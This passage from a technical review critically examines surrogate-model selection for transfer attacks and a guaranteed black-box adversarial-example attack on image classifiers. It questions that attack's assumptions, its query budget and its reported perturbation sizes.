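Most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 when compared with one another, with a median of about 0.45. Cox and Bunzel therefore suggest using at least one surrogate that scores about 0.55 or more against the target and at least one that scores about 0.35 or less. They recommend at least three surrogates in total, preferably five or more. A regression would then estimate the overall risk from the attack results.

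Cox and Bunzel report no experiments with this procedure and don't specify the regression. Computing CKA requires the target's activations, so the procedure is better suited to an owner testing a model before release than to an outside tester. Similarity also doesn't always predict transfer. In the digit experiments, the surrogate whose gradient signs agreed most with the target's had a lower transfer rate than the one whose signs agreed least.

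Testing varied surrogates is still sensible. The owner should look at each surrogate's result as well as the overall estimate, because an attacker needs only one good surrogate, and averaging could hide it.

### A guarantee of finding an adversarial example

Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, propose a black-box attack with a mathematical guarantee of success, which could be used to prove that a model isn't robust. The attack works on one image x at a time:

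1. Draw 10,000 images from a separate collection, pick the 299 closest to x, and get the target's labels for them and for x.
2. Train a surrogate on these labelled images.
3. Run BIM with momentum on the surrogate to find a perturbed image within a chosen distance R of x in the maximum norm.
4. Send this image to the target. Stop if the target gives it the same wrong label as the surrogate does.
5. Otherwise, add the image and the target's label to the training set. Restrict the next search to a smaller box around this image, whose radius is t times the distance between the last two perturbed images, with t = 0.99.
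6. Return to step 2.

The guarantee relies on three assumptions about the surrogates:

- In every round, the attack finds an image in the current box that the surrogate mislabels.
- Every surrogate reproduces the target's label on all its training images with a minimum confidence. Half the difference between its two highest probabilities must exceed a fixed margin m.
- The surrogates are differentiable, and one number G limits how fast their probabilities can change in every round. Changing every pixel by at most d changes each probability by at most G · d.

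The boxes keep shrinking, so successive perturbed images eventually lie less than m/G apart. Each of the surrogate's probabilities then changes by less than m from one image to the next, which is too little to change its label. By the first assumption, the surrogate's label for the newest image is wrong, so its label for the previous image is wrong too. The previous image is already in the training set, where the surrogate's labels match the target's, so the target must also have mislabelled it.

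The argument is valid, but it depends mostly on the first assumption. Suppose the target labels every image within distance R of x correctly. The surrogate must then also label each previous image correctly, with the required margin. Once the box is small enough, it contains no image that the surrogate mislabels, so the attack on the surrogate fails and the assumption no longer holds. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to a robust target, and a tester doesn't know in advance whether the assumption will hold in every round.

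The number of rounds can also be large. The guarantee takes effect in the first round n − 1 for which

tⁿ⁻¹ · R ≤ m/G.

With the paper's settings of t = 0.99 and R = 0.125, and invented values of m = 0.1 and G = 100, the guarantee applies only after 481 rounds. Most of the tests allowed 500 queries per image, and the first training set used 300 of them, which left at most 200 rounds. Counting those 300 queries is good practice, but it means the experiments may have ended long before the guarantee applied. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the stated budget was only 300 queries, all of which the first training set would use.

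The method found an adversarial example for all 100 test images in every experiment. Against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with only labels available, the four versions of older attacks also succeeded on all 100, so the comparison depends on the size of the changes. The new method's average distance was 0.153 in the maximum norm, compared with 0.180 for the closest older attack. On the 0–255 scale, these are about 39 and 46, far above the common limit of 8.

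The average of 0.153 is also larger than the stated starting radius of 0.125, as are the averages in two of the other three ImageNet tests. This shouldn't be possible if every search stayed within that radius. Chistyakova and Pautov don't explain the difference, so anyone who wants to use the method to prove that a model isn't robust should check directly that each perturbed image is within the limit and that the target mislabels it. An image that meets both conditions is proof without the guarantee.
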